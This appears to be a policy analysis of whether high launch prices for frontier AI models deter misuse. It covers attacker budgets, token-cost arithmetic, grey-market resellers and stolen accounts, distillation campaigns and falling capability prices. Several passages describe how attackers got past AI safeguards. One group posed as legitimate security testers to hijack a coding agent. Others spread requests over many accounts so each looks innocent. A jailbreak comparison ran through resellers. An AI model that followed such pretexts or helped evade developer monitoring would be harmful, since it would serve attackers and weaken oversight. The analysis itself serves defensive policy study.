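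People who sell undisclosed flaws can earn more from a single sale. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into iPhones. Such brokers say they supply governments, so their prices also give some idea of what states will pay. The US government requested $73.4 billion for its National Intelligence Program for 2025, and 0.1% of that would pay for the HAWK research more than 700 times.

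At the low end of the market, criminals sell each other chatbots for writing scams and malware. FraudGPT cost $200 a month in 2023, and the security company Palo Alto Networks found WormGPT 4 on sale for $50 a month in late 2025. Buyers may be willing to pay more, so these prices are only a lower limit on their budgets. But the prices are close to those of ordinary AI subscriptions, which suggests that a price high enough to deter small-time fraudsters would also deter many honest subscribers.

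Terrorists' budgets vary more than those of any other group of attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts attackers by how much money they have, using records of past attacks with costs converted to 2026 dollars.

| Budget | Example |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 (at most $75) |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted bombing of German trains in 2006 |
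| $50,000 to $1 million | Attacks of 11 September 2001 (about $900,000) |
| $1 million to $10 million | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti gang |
| Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme (about $69 million) |

Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell into the two lowest spending groups. These figures record what people spent, which isn't always the most they could have spent, since a man who buys a knife for an attack may have plenty of money left.

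### How far would the price have to rise?

An attacker drops out when the token bill exceeds the most they would spend on tokens. The price can therefore rise by a factor of

(most the attacker would spend on tokens) ÷ (token bill at today's price)

before that happens. For a ransomware gang, suppose as before that the model raises the chance of payment by five percentage points, and that other costs and expected punishment come to $1,500. At Coveware's median payment, the extra chance is worth $7,000, which leaves $5,500 for tokens. If breaking into a company takes ten runs at $50 each, the bill is $500 and the price can rise elevenfold.

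The table assumes that attackers who want something other than money would spend a tenth of their budget on tokens. It also assumes that an attacker looking for advice needs a million output tokens, about as much text as ten novels, and pays Fable 5.2's price.

| Attacker | Token bill today | Most they would spend on tokens | Drops out when price rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief searching for flaws in small financial programs | $3,476 | $3,694 | 1.06 |
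| Fraudster with $50 a month, writing 1,000 letters | $20 | $50 | 2.5 |
| Lone attacker with $1,000, seeking advice | $40 | $100 | 2.5 |
| State programme with $10 million, doing research like that on HAWK | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 |
| Ransomware gang attacking one company | $500 | $5,500 | 11 |
| Developer of a $5 million iPhone exploit | $100,000 (a guess) | $5 million | 50 |
| Terrorist cell with $50,000, seeking advice | $40 | $5,000 | 125 |
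| Group with Aum Shinrikyo's $69 million, seeking advice | $40 | $6.9 million | 172,500 |

Only the first row comes from an experiment, and the others could easily be off by several times. For example, a lone attacker who would spend all of the $1,000 on tokens drops out when the price rises by a factor of 25, not 2.5. But the factors in the table run from about 1 to over 170,000, so errors of that size don't change the general picture. Mythos Preview's launch price, the highest in its series, was about three times Mythos 5.2's current price. A threefold increase would price out the first three attackers in the table but not the rest.

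Richer attackers are not always harder to price out. The small state programme can spend far more than the terrorist cell, but it drops out at a lower price because its research needs many more tokens. Pricing out a large intelligence agency would require raising prices by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

The table also omits any cheaper model an attacker could use instead. In the Windows tests, Opus 4.8, a model on general sale, produced no complete exploits, while Mythos Preview produced eight. An attacker who needs such exploits has good reason to pay extra. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that discoveries surged after Mythos Preview's release, but that spending on the search surged at the same time and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. A high price on the top model would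 therefore probably drive away more customers who hunt for flaws than customers who build exploits, even though exploit builders can do damage more directly.

### Misuse that needs little text

A high per-token price does least to deter someone who wants advice, for example on making a biological weapon. If a hundredfold price increase raised the cost of a million tokens from $40 to $4,000, that would still be less than a tenth of one per cent of what Aum Shinrikyo spent on sarin. Most of the cost of a weapons programme goes on people, equipment and materials, which token prices don't affect.

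A developer would have to charge $25,000 per million output tokens, 625 times the current price, for the advice to use up half of a $50,000 budget. An honest customer now pays $24 on Fable 5.2 for a job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000. The same job would cost $15,000 if the input price rose in proportion. Almost all honest customers would have left long before the price reached that level.

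A safeguard that blocks the request doesn't depend on the attacker's budget, so it is a better tool against this kind of misuse. Price could matter more if attackers relied on AI agents for weeks of research instead of asking questions, because their token bill might then be closer to the one for HAWK.

### Paying once and selling to many

An exploit is software, so copying it costs almost nothing. If making one takes $2,000 in tokens and twenty gangs split the cost, each pays $100. If the model's developer raised the token price tenfold, each gang would pay $1,000, which is still little compared with a $140,000 ransom.

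A single gang can spread the cost in the same way by using the exploit on several victims. The gang in the ransomware example could spend $5,500 on tokens for each victim. If it uses a $2,000 exploit only once, it drops out when the price rises by a factor of 2.75. If it uses the exploit on twenty companies with the same odds each time, it can tolerate a price increase by a factor of 55.

The relevant amount is what all the eventual users together would pay for the result, not what the account holder alone would pay. This weakens a high launch price as a filter even against petty abusers, because someone who cannot afford the model can buy its output from someone who can. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes such a seller, based in Britain, who used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write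 the difficult parts without Claude. Buyers needed neither the skill to write ransomware nor an Anthropic account. Twenty sales at the lowest price would bring in $8,000.

The people who eventually use an exploit may pay nothing for it. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals among many other victims, used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed at its own expense. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked the exploit, so anyone could copy it for free.

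Some attacks can't be copied like this. A romance scammer who uses a model to chat with victims needs new tokens for every conversation. An exploit also loses value as more people use it, because defenders notice and install the patch, so a seller can't keep adding buyers indefinitely. A high token price might encourage attackers to switch from conversations with individual victims to products they can resell.

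### The case of commercial spyware

Governments have been buying expensive hacking tools from private companies for years. The best known is Pegasus, a tool made by the Israeli company NSO Group that can take over a phone and read its messages. The New York Times published NSO's prices in 2016. NSO used a two-part tariff, with a fixed fee of $500,000 for installation and a separate charge for the phones targeted. Spying on ten iPhones cost $650,000, so the first ten cost $115,000 each including installation. A hundred more phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each.

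People with ordinary personal grudges could not pay that price. In 2021 NSO said it had 60 customers in 40 countries, all of them government agencies. If a high price selects for responsible buyers, it should have done so here, because these customers had large budgets, public duties and much to lose from a scandal.

Some of NSO's customers abused its Pegasus spyware anyway. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Mexican federal agencies had spent about $80 million on NSO's spyware, and that its targets included journalists, human rights lawyers and anti-corruption activists. In 2021 a group of news organisations, working with Amnesty International, obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. The list included at least 180 journalists. NSO denied that it had anything to do with Pegasus targets, but Amnesty found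 traces of the spyware on dozens of the phones it examined.

A government that wants to silence its critics may value access to their phones as highly as another values access to a terrorist's, so price couldn't separate the two. The high price probably did reduce total harm, because spyware of this quality at $100 a phone would have attracted far more abusers. But NSO sold only to governments, and only with an export licence from Israel, so petty criminals could not have bought Pegasus at any price. It is therefore unclear how much of the exclusion was due to price. Even together, the high price and vetting still let in customers who did serious harm.

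NSO maintained that its customers ran Pegasus themselves and that it could not see whom they targeted. An AI developer that sells access through an API can look for signs of abuse as it happens, and could do so quite closely with 60 customers instead of millions.

### What accounts have real attackers used?

AI developers' reports on the attackers they catch mostly describe people using ordinary products. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few. The group had told the model it was doing legitimate security testing.

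Money evidently did not limit either of them. Zhang lists Claude subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and a single $500,000 ransom would cover the $100 plan for over 400 years. In June 2025, however, OpenAI reported that a Russian-speaking malware writer had signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after one conversation. A charge for every new account would at least have made this more expensive.

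An attack can also involve thousands of accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models. If each account had cost $100 to open, the total would have been $2.4 million, which an AI company could probably afford but the malware writer could not.

These reports cover only attackers whom the developers caught, so they can't show who stayed away because of the price. They also rarely include what attackers paid. Still, they are strong evidence that well-funded attackers use commercial AI models, and that an ordinary account and a plausible story are enough to get access.

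### Where budgets do limit attackers

A higher price reduces what attackers with little money can do, even if they don't give up. Success on AISI's hacking tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the token allowance doubles. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the price rises tenfold, a budget that used to buy 50 million tokens buys only 5 million, and the success rate falls from 30% to about 12%.

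Higher prices also limit attackers to shorter tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 50 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about 14 hours, compared with about two hours with 2.5 million tokens. A twentyfold price increase would have the same effect on an attacker with a fixed budget. No model that AISI tested could take over the simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an attacker who couldn't afford that many would have failed.

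The sums are small, though. If 50 million tokens cost about $10, a twentyfold price increase brings the bill to $200. An increase of that size might stop a casual attacker, but it wouldn't stop a criminal gang. It would stop more people on longer tasks, since AISI expects work that takes a human a week to need billions of tokens.

Low-margin crime is more sensitive to price. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. In a simulation in October 2025, GPT-5 checked 2,849 recently launched contracts at a cost of $3,476 and found two that it could rob of a total of $3,694. The profit was $218, which a price increase of just over 6% would have eliminated. Nearly all of the cost came from checking contracts where the model found nothing, which is typical of attacks that try many targets for small gains.

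But such margins can change quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If the cost of the whole search had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about $1,036, and the developer would have had to more than triple its price to bring the thief back to breaking even. A thief who could rule out half of the contracts in advance would double that margin. The takings also vary widely. From one contract that real thieves had already robbed, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulation, while the newer Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. A thief who expected to find another contract like it would pay almost any launch price for the better model.

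## How do resellers and stolen accounts undo the price?

Someone who can't afford a model's official price may be able to get the same model from a reseller for a small fraction of it. Resale is the last of the three things that Varian says can stop a seller from charging different prices. Suppose a developer charges companies $500 a month and students $50 for the same access, and 100 of each sign up, bringing in $55,000. If each student then lets one company use their account for $200, each company saves $300, each student makes $150, and the developer gets only $5,000. Economists call this arbitrage, which means buying a product where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive.

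Resellers can undercut a high launch price because it is rarely the only price. Developers also give away trial credit, offer discounts to schools and start-ups, and sell flat-rate subscriptions. A reseller can get access at the lowest of these prices, or use stolen access, which costs even less, and sell it below the launch price.

### What a higher official price does for a reseller

A reseller earns the resale price minus the cost of getting the access. Buyers want to pay less than the official price because buying from a reseller is riskier. A higher official price therefore lets resellers charge more. Whether it also raises their costs depends on where they get the access.

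| Source of access | Reseller's cost per token if the official price doubles |
|---|---|
| Free credit worth a fixed number of dollars | Doubles |
| Percentage discount for schools or companies | Doubles |
| Flat subscription with unchanged limits | Stays the same |
| Stolen account with a spending limit in dollars | Doubles |
| Stolen account with no spending limit | Stays the same |

A thief who steals an account with a $10,000 limit gets $10,000 of usage whatever a token costs, so a higher price just means fewer tokens. If the account has no limit, the number of tokens stolen depends on how fast the thief can send requests and how soon the owner notices, so doubling the official price doubles the value of what the thief takes. Willison (2026), commenting on the resale trade, asked AI companies for strict spending caps that stop an application from working once its spending reaches a set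 amount. Such caps would also remove much of the extra reward thieves get from a high launch price.

A high price also leaves fewer accounts to steal. If doubling the price halves the number of customers, and each account without a spending limit is worth twice as much to a thief, the total value thieves could steal stays the same. But the remaining customers mostly have large budgets, and they are probably the least likely to set a low spending limit.

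Competition between resellers pushes the resale price down towards what the access costs them. If that access comes from theft or flat subscriptions, the official price could double without changing the resale price. In the Chinese resale trade, prices may be falling towards resellers' costs. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* reports that profit margins of over 50% attracted so many sellers that a price war broke out, and many of the smaller ones quit.

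### China's transfer stations

Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) gives the fullest account of this trade. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but many Chinese developers reach it through "transfer stations", servers abroad that forward customers' requests to Anthropic and send back the answers. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Stations usually charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that officially cost a dollar, and some charge as little as 10% of the official price.

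Other sellers charge even less. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 of these services and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or less than two US cents per dollar of usage.

At 10% of the official price, the job that costs $24 on Fable 5.2 would cost $2.40. Even Mythos Preview's launch price of $125 per million output tokens would have fallen to $12.50, less than a third of Fable 5.2's current official price. To make these buyers pay $125, a developer would have to charge everyone else $1,250.

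The trade in model access is large and fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000.

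Most buyers seem to be ordinary users. Qian lists professors, students, tech workers, hobbyists and companies that use the models internally, as well as smaller resellers who buy in bulk. Wallstreetcn adds people who use AI too little to justify a subscription. The cheapest ChatGPT Plus subscription costs about 140 yuan a month, while resellers often sell a million tokens for a few yuan. Among these light users, a flat fee designed for regular users has created demand for resale.

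### How resellers pay for the discount

Qian reports that Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" because a station can profit from the same customer in three ways.

Resellers can get access cheaply by collecting free credit across many accounts, buying other people's unused allowances, exploiting corporate and educational discounts, and splitting subscriptions between customers. Wallstreetcn mentions sellers who split each subscription between 20 people, which would reduce the cost of a $200 plan to $10 per customer. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards and cost the reseller almost nothing, but Qian found it hard to establish how many.

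Resellers can also supply a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular ones. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the advertised model. Two of the three resellers offered a "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4, a small open-weight model. The researchers' identification method was right 96% of the time on models they had set up themselves, so its errors can't explain 11 mismatches. However, the three resellers may not be typical of the other 14.

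In the audit's most striking result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Qian cites this as a sign of model swapping. But Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, so the cause may be something else, such as a fault in how the resellers passed on the questions or answers.

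Some sellers deliver the right model but inflate the bill. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. With a 90% discount, the input for a 1,000-token request would cost between about half and six times the official price. The same addition would hardly matter on a million-token request.

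The last source of income is the customers' data. Every question and answer passes through the operator's server, and records of an AI model solving real programming problems are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access mainly serves to attract customers, and that the real profit comes from these records. Qian treats systematic harvesting of these records as unverified, but the claim has since gained some support. In September, Anthropic accused Chinese labs of buying users' transcripts from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report.

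A reseller that can sell its customers' data can charge them less than the access costs. Valuable code sent by a customer helps cover the difference, but a budget measured in dollars doesn't include the value of that code. A reseller could therefore prefer a poor but skilled programmer to a rich customer with dull requests.

### Accounts that someone else pays for

A thief can use a stolen account directly or sell access to it. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, thinks high prices for scarce AI computing make this profitable. It has dealt with cases where attackers connected stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. Unit 42 doesn't make clear whether one victim received the whole bill. Brokers also sell companies' developer accounts on criminal marketplaces, so resellers don't have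 to steal them.

The clearest evidence that stolen access is resold comes from the security company CrowdStrike. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes an intruder who took over a company's cloud account in May 2026 and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes before the cloud service throttled the account. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, so CrowdStrike concluded that many probably came from the intruder's customers.

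These customers paid the developer nothing, though they may have paid the intruder. The case for a high launch price relies on the developer being able to trace payments, but tracing the payment here would have led to the victim.

A payment card can fail to identify its user even if it isn't stolen. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist into payment cards that draw on cryptocurrency. Some issuers did not ask for identity information or did not check it properly, and a few advertised this as an advantage. Chinese users often pay for American AI models with these cards.

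### The distillation campaigns

The largest known users of resold access are other AI companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the answers to train their own models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

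The labs got their access from commercial resellers, which spread the traffic over so many accounts that banning one made little difference. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Those customers provided income, and their traffic also made the labs harder to spot.

Price probably did not drive the labs to resellers. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges would have cost about $800,000 at $25 per million output tokens. An AI company could pay that, but Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so the labs could not buy access openly. A tenfold price increase might have made a lab more selective about its questions, but developing the same abilities itself would have cost far more.

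The campaigns continued after the disclosure. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. By September, Anthropic was alleging 151 million exchanges through about 5,000 accounts, according to China Money Network. The two counts may cover different periods or define accounts differently. Taken at face value, they imply about 1,200 exchanges per account in the June figures and 30,000 in the September ones. Anthropic also said that some labs had secretly passed their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*). Those customers were using Claude without knowing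 it, at whatever price the Chinese lab charged.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. Resellers evidently had it almost at once. A high launch price is supposed to give the developer some months, but it may delay a well-connected buyer by only a day.

### Mythos Preview on launch day

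A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak to work out where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

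The group reportedly did not use Mythos Preview for cyberattacks, but it had used the model regularly since the announcement and still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. Anthropic had given access to only about 40 companies, which should have made unusual activity easier to notice than in a general release.

The official price made no difference to these people, and a price ten times as high wouldn't have either. Anthropic's vetting of its customers didn't stop them, because they came in through a supplier. A high price could have helped only indirectly, by reducing the number of people with access. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies, and that a leak was therefore bound to happen. If each of 5,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given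 month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 39%. With 500 people, it is 5%. So a smaller launch leaks less often, whether the developer keeps it small by price or by invitation.

### Does a high price merely shift attackers?

A high price would exclude no harmful users if every attacker who refused to pay it went to a reseller instead. Qian comes close to this view, arguing that blocking access rarely stops determined users and that a terrorist could use the same methods as an excluded developer. That is plausible for determined attackers, but for others it depends on how well resold access substitutes for official access.

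In the invented market from earlier, an official price of $500 removed all 900 petty abusers, who valued a month's access at $0 to $100. A reseller might then offer the same access at 10% of that price ($50), or at 3% ($15). Abusers may value resold access less than official access, because it might be fake or stop working.

| How much less abusers value resold access | Abusers who buy at $50 (10%) | Abusers who buy at $15 (3%) |
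|---|---|---|
| No less | 450 | 765 |
| A quarter less | 300 | 720 |
| Half less | 0 | 630 |

At an official price of $20 with no resale, 720 of them bought. A reseller charging $15 therefore undoes most of the filter's effect even if its product is poor, while one charging $50 does so only if its product is fairly good. The high official price would still have driven away 4,320 more legitimate users than a $20 price would. Many of them could also buy from the reseller, but some have employers who would never allow it.

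The risk of getting a fake model may not, by itself, put many people off buying resold access. If half of all sellers supply the wrong model, and a buyer notices only after paying, the buyer pays for two tries on average, so a 90% discount becomes an 80% one. Someone who needs a frontier model for a hard task will at least notice when the task fails. A petty abuser who wants scam letters may not need the real model.

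Interruptions matter more for long jobs. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, four had closed by the time they finished writing. Wallstreetcn reports that some sellers have disappeared with their customers' prepaid money and that police have detained some operators. Losing the connection would disrupt an AI agent partway through hours of work inside a company's network. Costs would also rise when a relay switches between accounts, because the customer would then pay full price for repeated text. If repeated text normally costs a tenth as much as new text, losing that saving cancels out a reseller's 90% discount on this part of the bill.

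A criminal also has to trust the reseller, who can read every prompt, including the name of the target, and could sell the information or use it for blackmail. That is a serious drawback for a ransomware gang, but a gang that can spend $5,500 on a $500 token bill can afford the official price anyway. It would use a reseller to hide from the developer, so a lower launch price would not persuade it to buy directly from the developer.

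Resellers hide their customers well. The developer sees only the reseller's accounts and location, and banning an account doesn't stop the person behind it. Qian adds that an attacker could spread a harmful project over several accounts so that each request looks innocent. But Qian goes too far in writing that the proxy operator, rather than the developer, controls the model for these users. If the reseller supplies the real model, the request still reaches the developer's computers, where a classifier can block it like any other.

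Resold models don't seem to be reliably easier to misuse. Zhang and colleagues sent three models harmful requests disguised with known jailbreaks, through both official APIs and resellers. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 under the most effective jailbreak through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. GPT-5 mini's score was higher through one reseller than through the official API, but only by 0.04 to 0.02.

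Nobody has measured what share of resold access goes to harmful users. Team Cymru could see how much data passed through the relays but could not read the prompts. Seventeen relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received. Markovic notes that this could fit large-scale automated querying. It could equally fit programming tools, which send a lot of code and get back short edits. Unit 42 says that many customers are developers who want cheap access. With tens of thousands of relays, even a small harmful share could mean many people, but the number of relays doesn't show how large that share is.

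Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is slightly more informative. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Except in one distillation case, the attackers used the cheaper Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. A high price may have kept attackers away, and resale may not have brought them back, but there are other possible reasons. Fable had been on sale for less than three of the nine months, its classifiers passed dangerous requests to a weaker model, and Mythos was open only to vetted users. The report also describes notable cases that Anthropic caught, not a random sample. Still, it counts against the idea that every serious attacker moves to the most expensive model as soon as it appears.

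### Do higher official prices increase resale?

In economic theory, higher prices should increase resale, at least where resellers rely on stolen accounts and flat subscriptions. Unit 42 makes the same link, and SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* predicts that the trade will spread worldwide as tokens get more expensive. Neither provides data on how resale changed after a price change.

The closest evidence comes from Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), which found that payments from cryptocurrency wallets with suspected links to China rise above normal in the days after a new American model comes out. The company says it can't confirm the cause. Customers may simply want the newest model, and would want it even if its official price were low. Only 40 of the 100 resellers in the company's survey accepted cryptocurrency, so these payments also cover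 only part of the market.

Some buyers say they use the grey market because it is cheaper. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper from a team that trains AI models for cybersecurity work, reports that the team studied the grey market to get Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more cheaply. The paper also describes accounts flowing through an East Asian hub to users in Southeast Asia, so the trade extends beyond China.

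Still, most of the known trade serves China, where Anthropic refuses to sell, so customers there would need a middleman even if Anthropic halved its prices. If price alone were enough to create this market, equally large ones should exist in poorer countries where Claude is officially sold. Perhaps they do, and researchers have looked less hard for them. Resellers also carry DeepSeek's models, which Chinese users can buy cheaply at home, so customers must also value having one account for everything.

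Anthropic's price cut in November is a poor test because the company released a new version of its top model on the same day, which could have attracted buyers by itself. A price cut on an unchanged model would be a better test. If resale of that model fell compared with resale of models whose prices hadn't changed, and fell in countries with official access as well as in China, that would be good evidence that high official prices encourage resale. Resale prices are easy to collect from price-comparison sites for relays. Sales volume is harder to collect because only the resellers know how many tokens they sell.

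## How soon do cheaper models offer the same capability?

Resellers offer the same model for less, but many attackers could use any model that can do the job, and the price of that capability falls quickly. A high launch price therefore delays these attackers only until the developer cuts its own price, a rival sells an equivalent model for less, or someone releases an equivalent open-weight model.

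A high launch price can delay only misuse that requires capabilities older models lack. It doesn't delay scam letters, for example, because cheap models can already write them.

### How fast does the price of a capability fall?

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, measured how quickly it became cheaper to match the scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on these questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Across all the scores, the yearly fall in price ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

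Suppose the cost of a $20,000 job, about what Anthropic spent on searching OpenBSD for flaws, falls by a factor of f each year. An attacker with a budget of B dollars can afford it after

log(20,000 ÷ B) ÷ log f years

| Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Months until it costs $5,000 | Months until it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $4,000 | 10 | 28 |
| 9-fold | $2,200 | 8 | 20 |
| 40-fold | $500 | 5 | 12 |
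| 900-fold | $22 | 2 | 7 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the launch price. Each doubling of the price adds nearly four months if costs fall 9-fold a year, or just over two months if they fall 40-fold, provided nobody else undercuts the developer in the meantime.

The upper rows of the table are probably the better guide to hard tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the general fall in the price of a given capability at "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch acknowledges that its older price data left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and that developers may have tuned cheap models to do well on the benchmarks. A newer comparison uses very hard maths problems. In April 2025 a model needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of them, and by December another needed only 5 million. Allowing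 for the different token prices, the cost fell about 3-fold in eight months, or 5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes another team's estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

None of these benchmarks involves hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides the nearest evidence, comparing open-weight models with closed ones of similar skill. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. At that pace, the cost would fall about 15-fold a year. In a second pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. But tasks that both models always solve are the easy ones. In a long attack on a simulated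 company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it.

### Do the best models themselves get cheaper?

All these figures are for a fixed capability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) instead tracked classes of models sorted by price. Prices halved every 1.10 years among cheap models (under $0.50 per million input tokens) and every 1.55 years among mid-priced models. Du found no clear trend among flagships (over $5), partly because a model whose price drops below $5 leaves the class. The fitted curves explained only 3% of the variation in price among flagships and only 19% among cheap models.

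Halving every 1.10 years is a fall of less than 2-fold a year, far slower than 9-fold. The two results are compatible, because developers keep putting better models into each price class. Someone who always wants the newest model may therefore keep paying about as much, while someone content with last year's capability pays much less. A rival can also end a price premium quickly. Du gives the example of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024. Within two quarters, DeepSeek was selling its own reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents.

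Prices for Anthropic's Mythos series have fallen faster than those for Du's flagships. The cuts between April and November are equivalent to a roughly 7-fold drop per year, and the models also improved.

### Could running costs keep new capabilities expensive?

A developer can choose to lower a high price, but a high running cost affects everyone who runs the model. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that such costs might delay the spread of powerful AI. Developers had begun to get better results by using more computing power to run models (inference) instead of to train them. If a new capability needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once, and each task costs up to 100 times as much.

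In that case, the first AI system that could do a person's job might cost more to run than the person costs to employ. Researchers could study it and show it to governments before it spread. Open-weight models would also be less dangerous, because anyone who downloaded one would still have to pay to run it, as would anyone who stole a closed model's weights. A high running cost would be a much better barrier than a high launch price, because rivals would have to pay it too and couldn't undercut it.

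Ord argued in a later post that these costs would be a lasting burden. In a 2026 article replying to that post, Epoch AI agrees that they can be large at first, but expects them to shrink as smaller models learn from larger ones, models reach answers in fewer tokens, and chips improve. In its hypothetical example, a programming job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If costs fall 10-fold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall 5-fold a year, it costs $10,000 and then $2,000. Epoch AI adds that the trend could slow, because very small models may never acquire strong general skills, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle in ways that benchmarks don't detect.

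The disagreement is mostly about how long the expensive period lasts. A launch price only has to deter misuse for the first months, so a temporary burden like the one Epoch AI accepts would be enough if it were large. For many attacks, the burden is small. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over AISI's harder test network for about $50 when it was new. Ord's argument applies better to jobs like the attack on HAWK, which cost $100,000 and would still cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year later at Epoch AI's rates.

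### How far behind are open-weight models?

When the same capability gets cheaper through price cuts or rival closed models, each model's developer still controls it. Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights, because nobody can take the copies back and users can remove the safeguards. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders.

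Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

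| Measured by | Open-weight model | Type of capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
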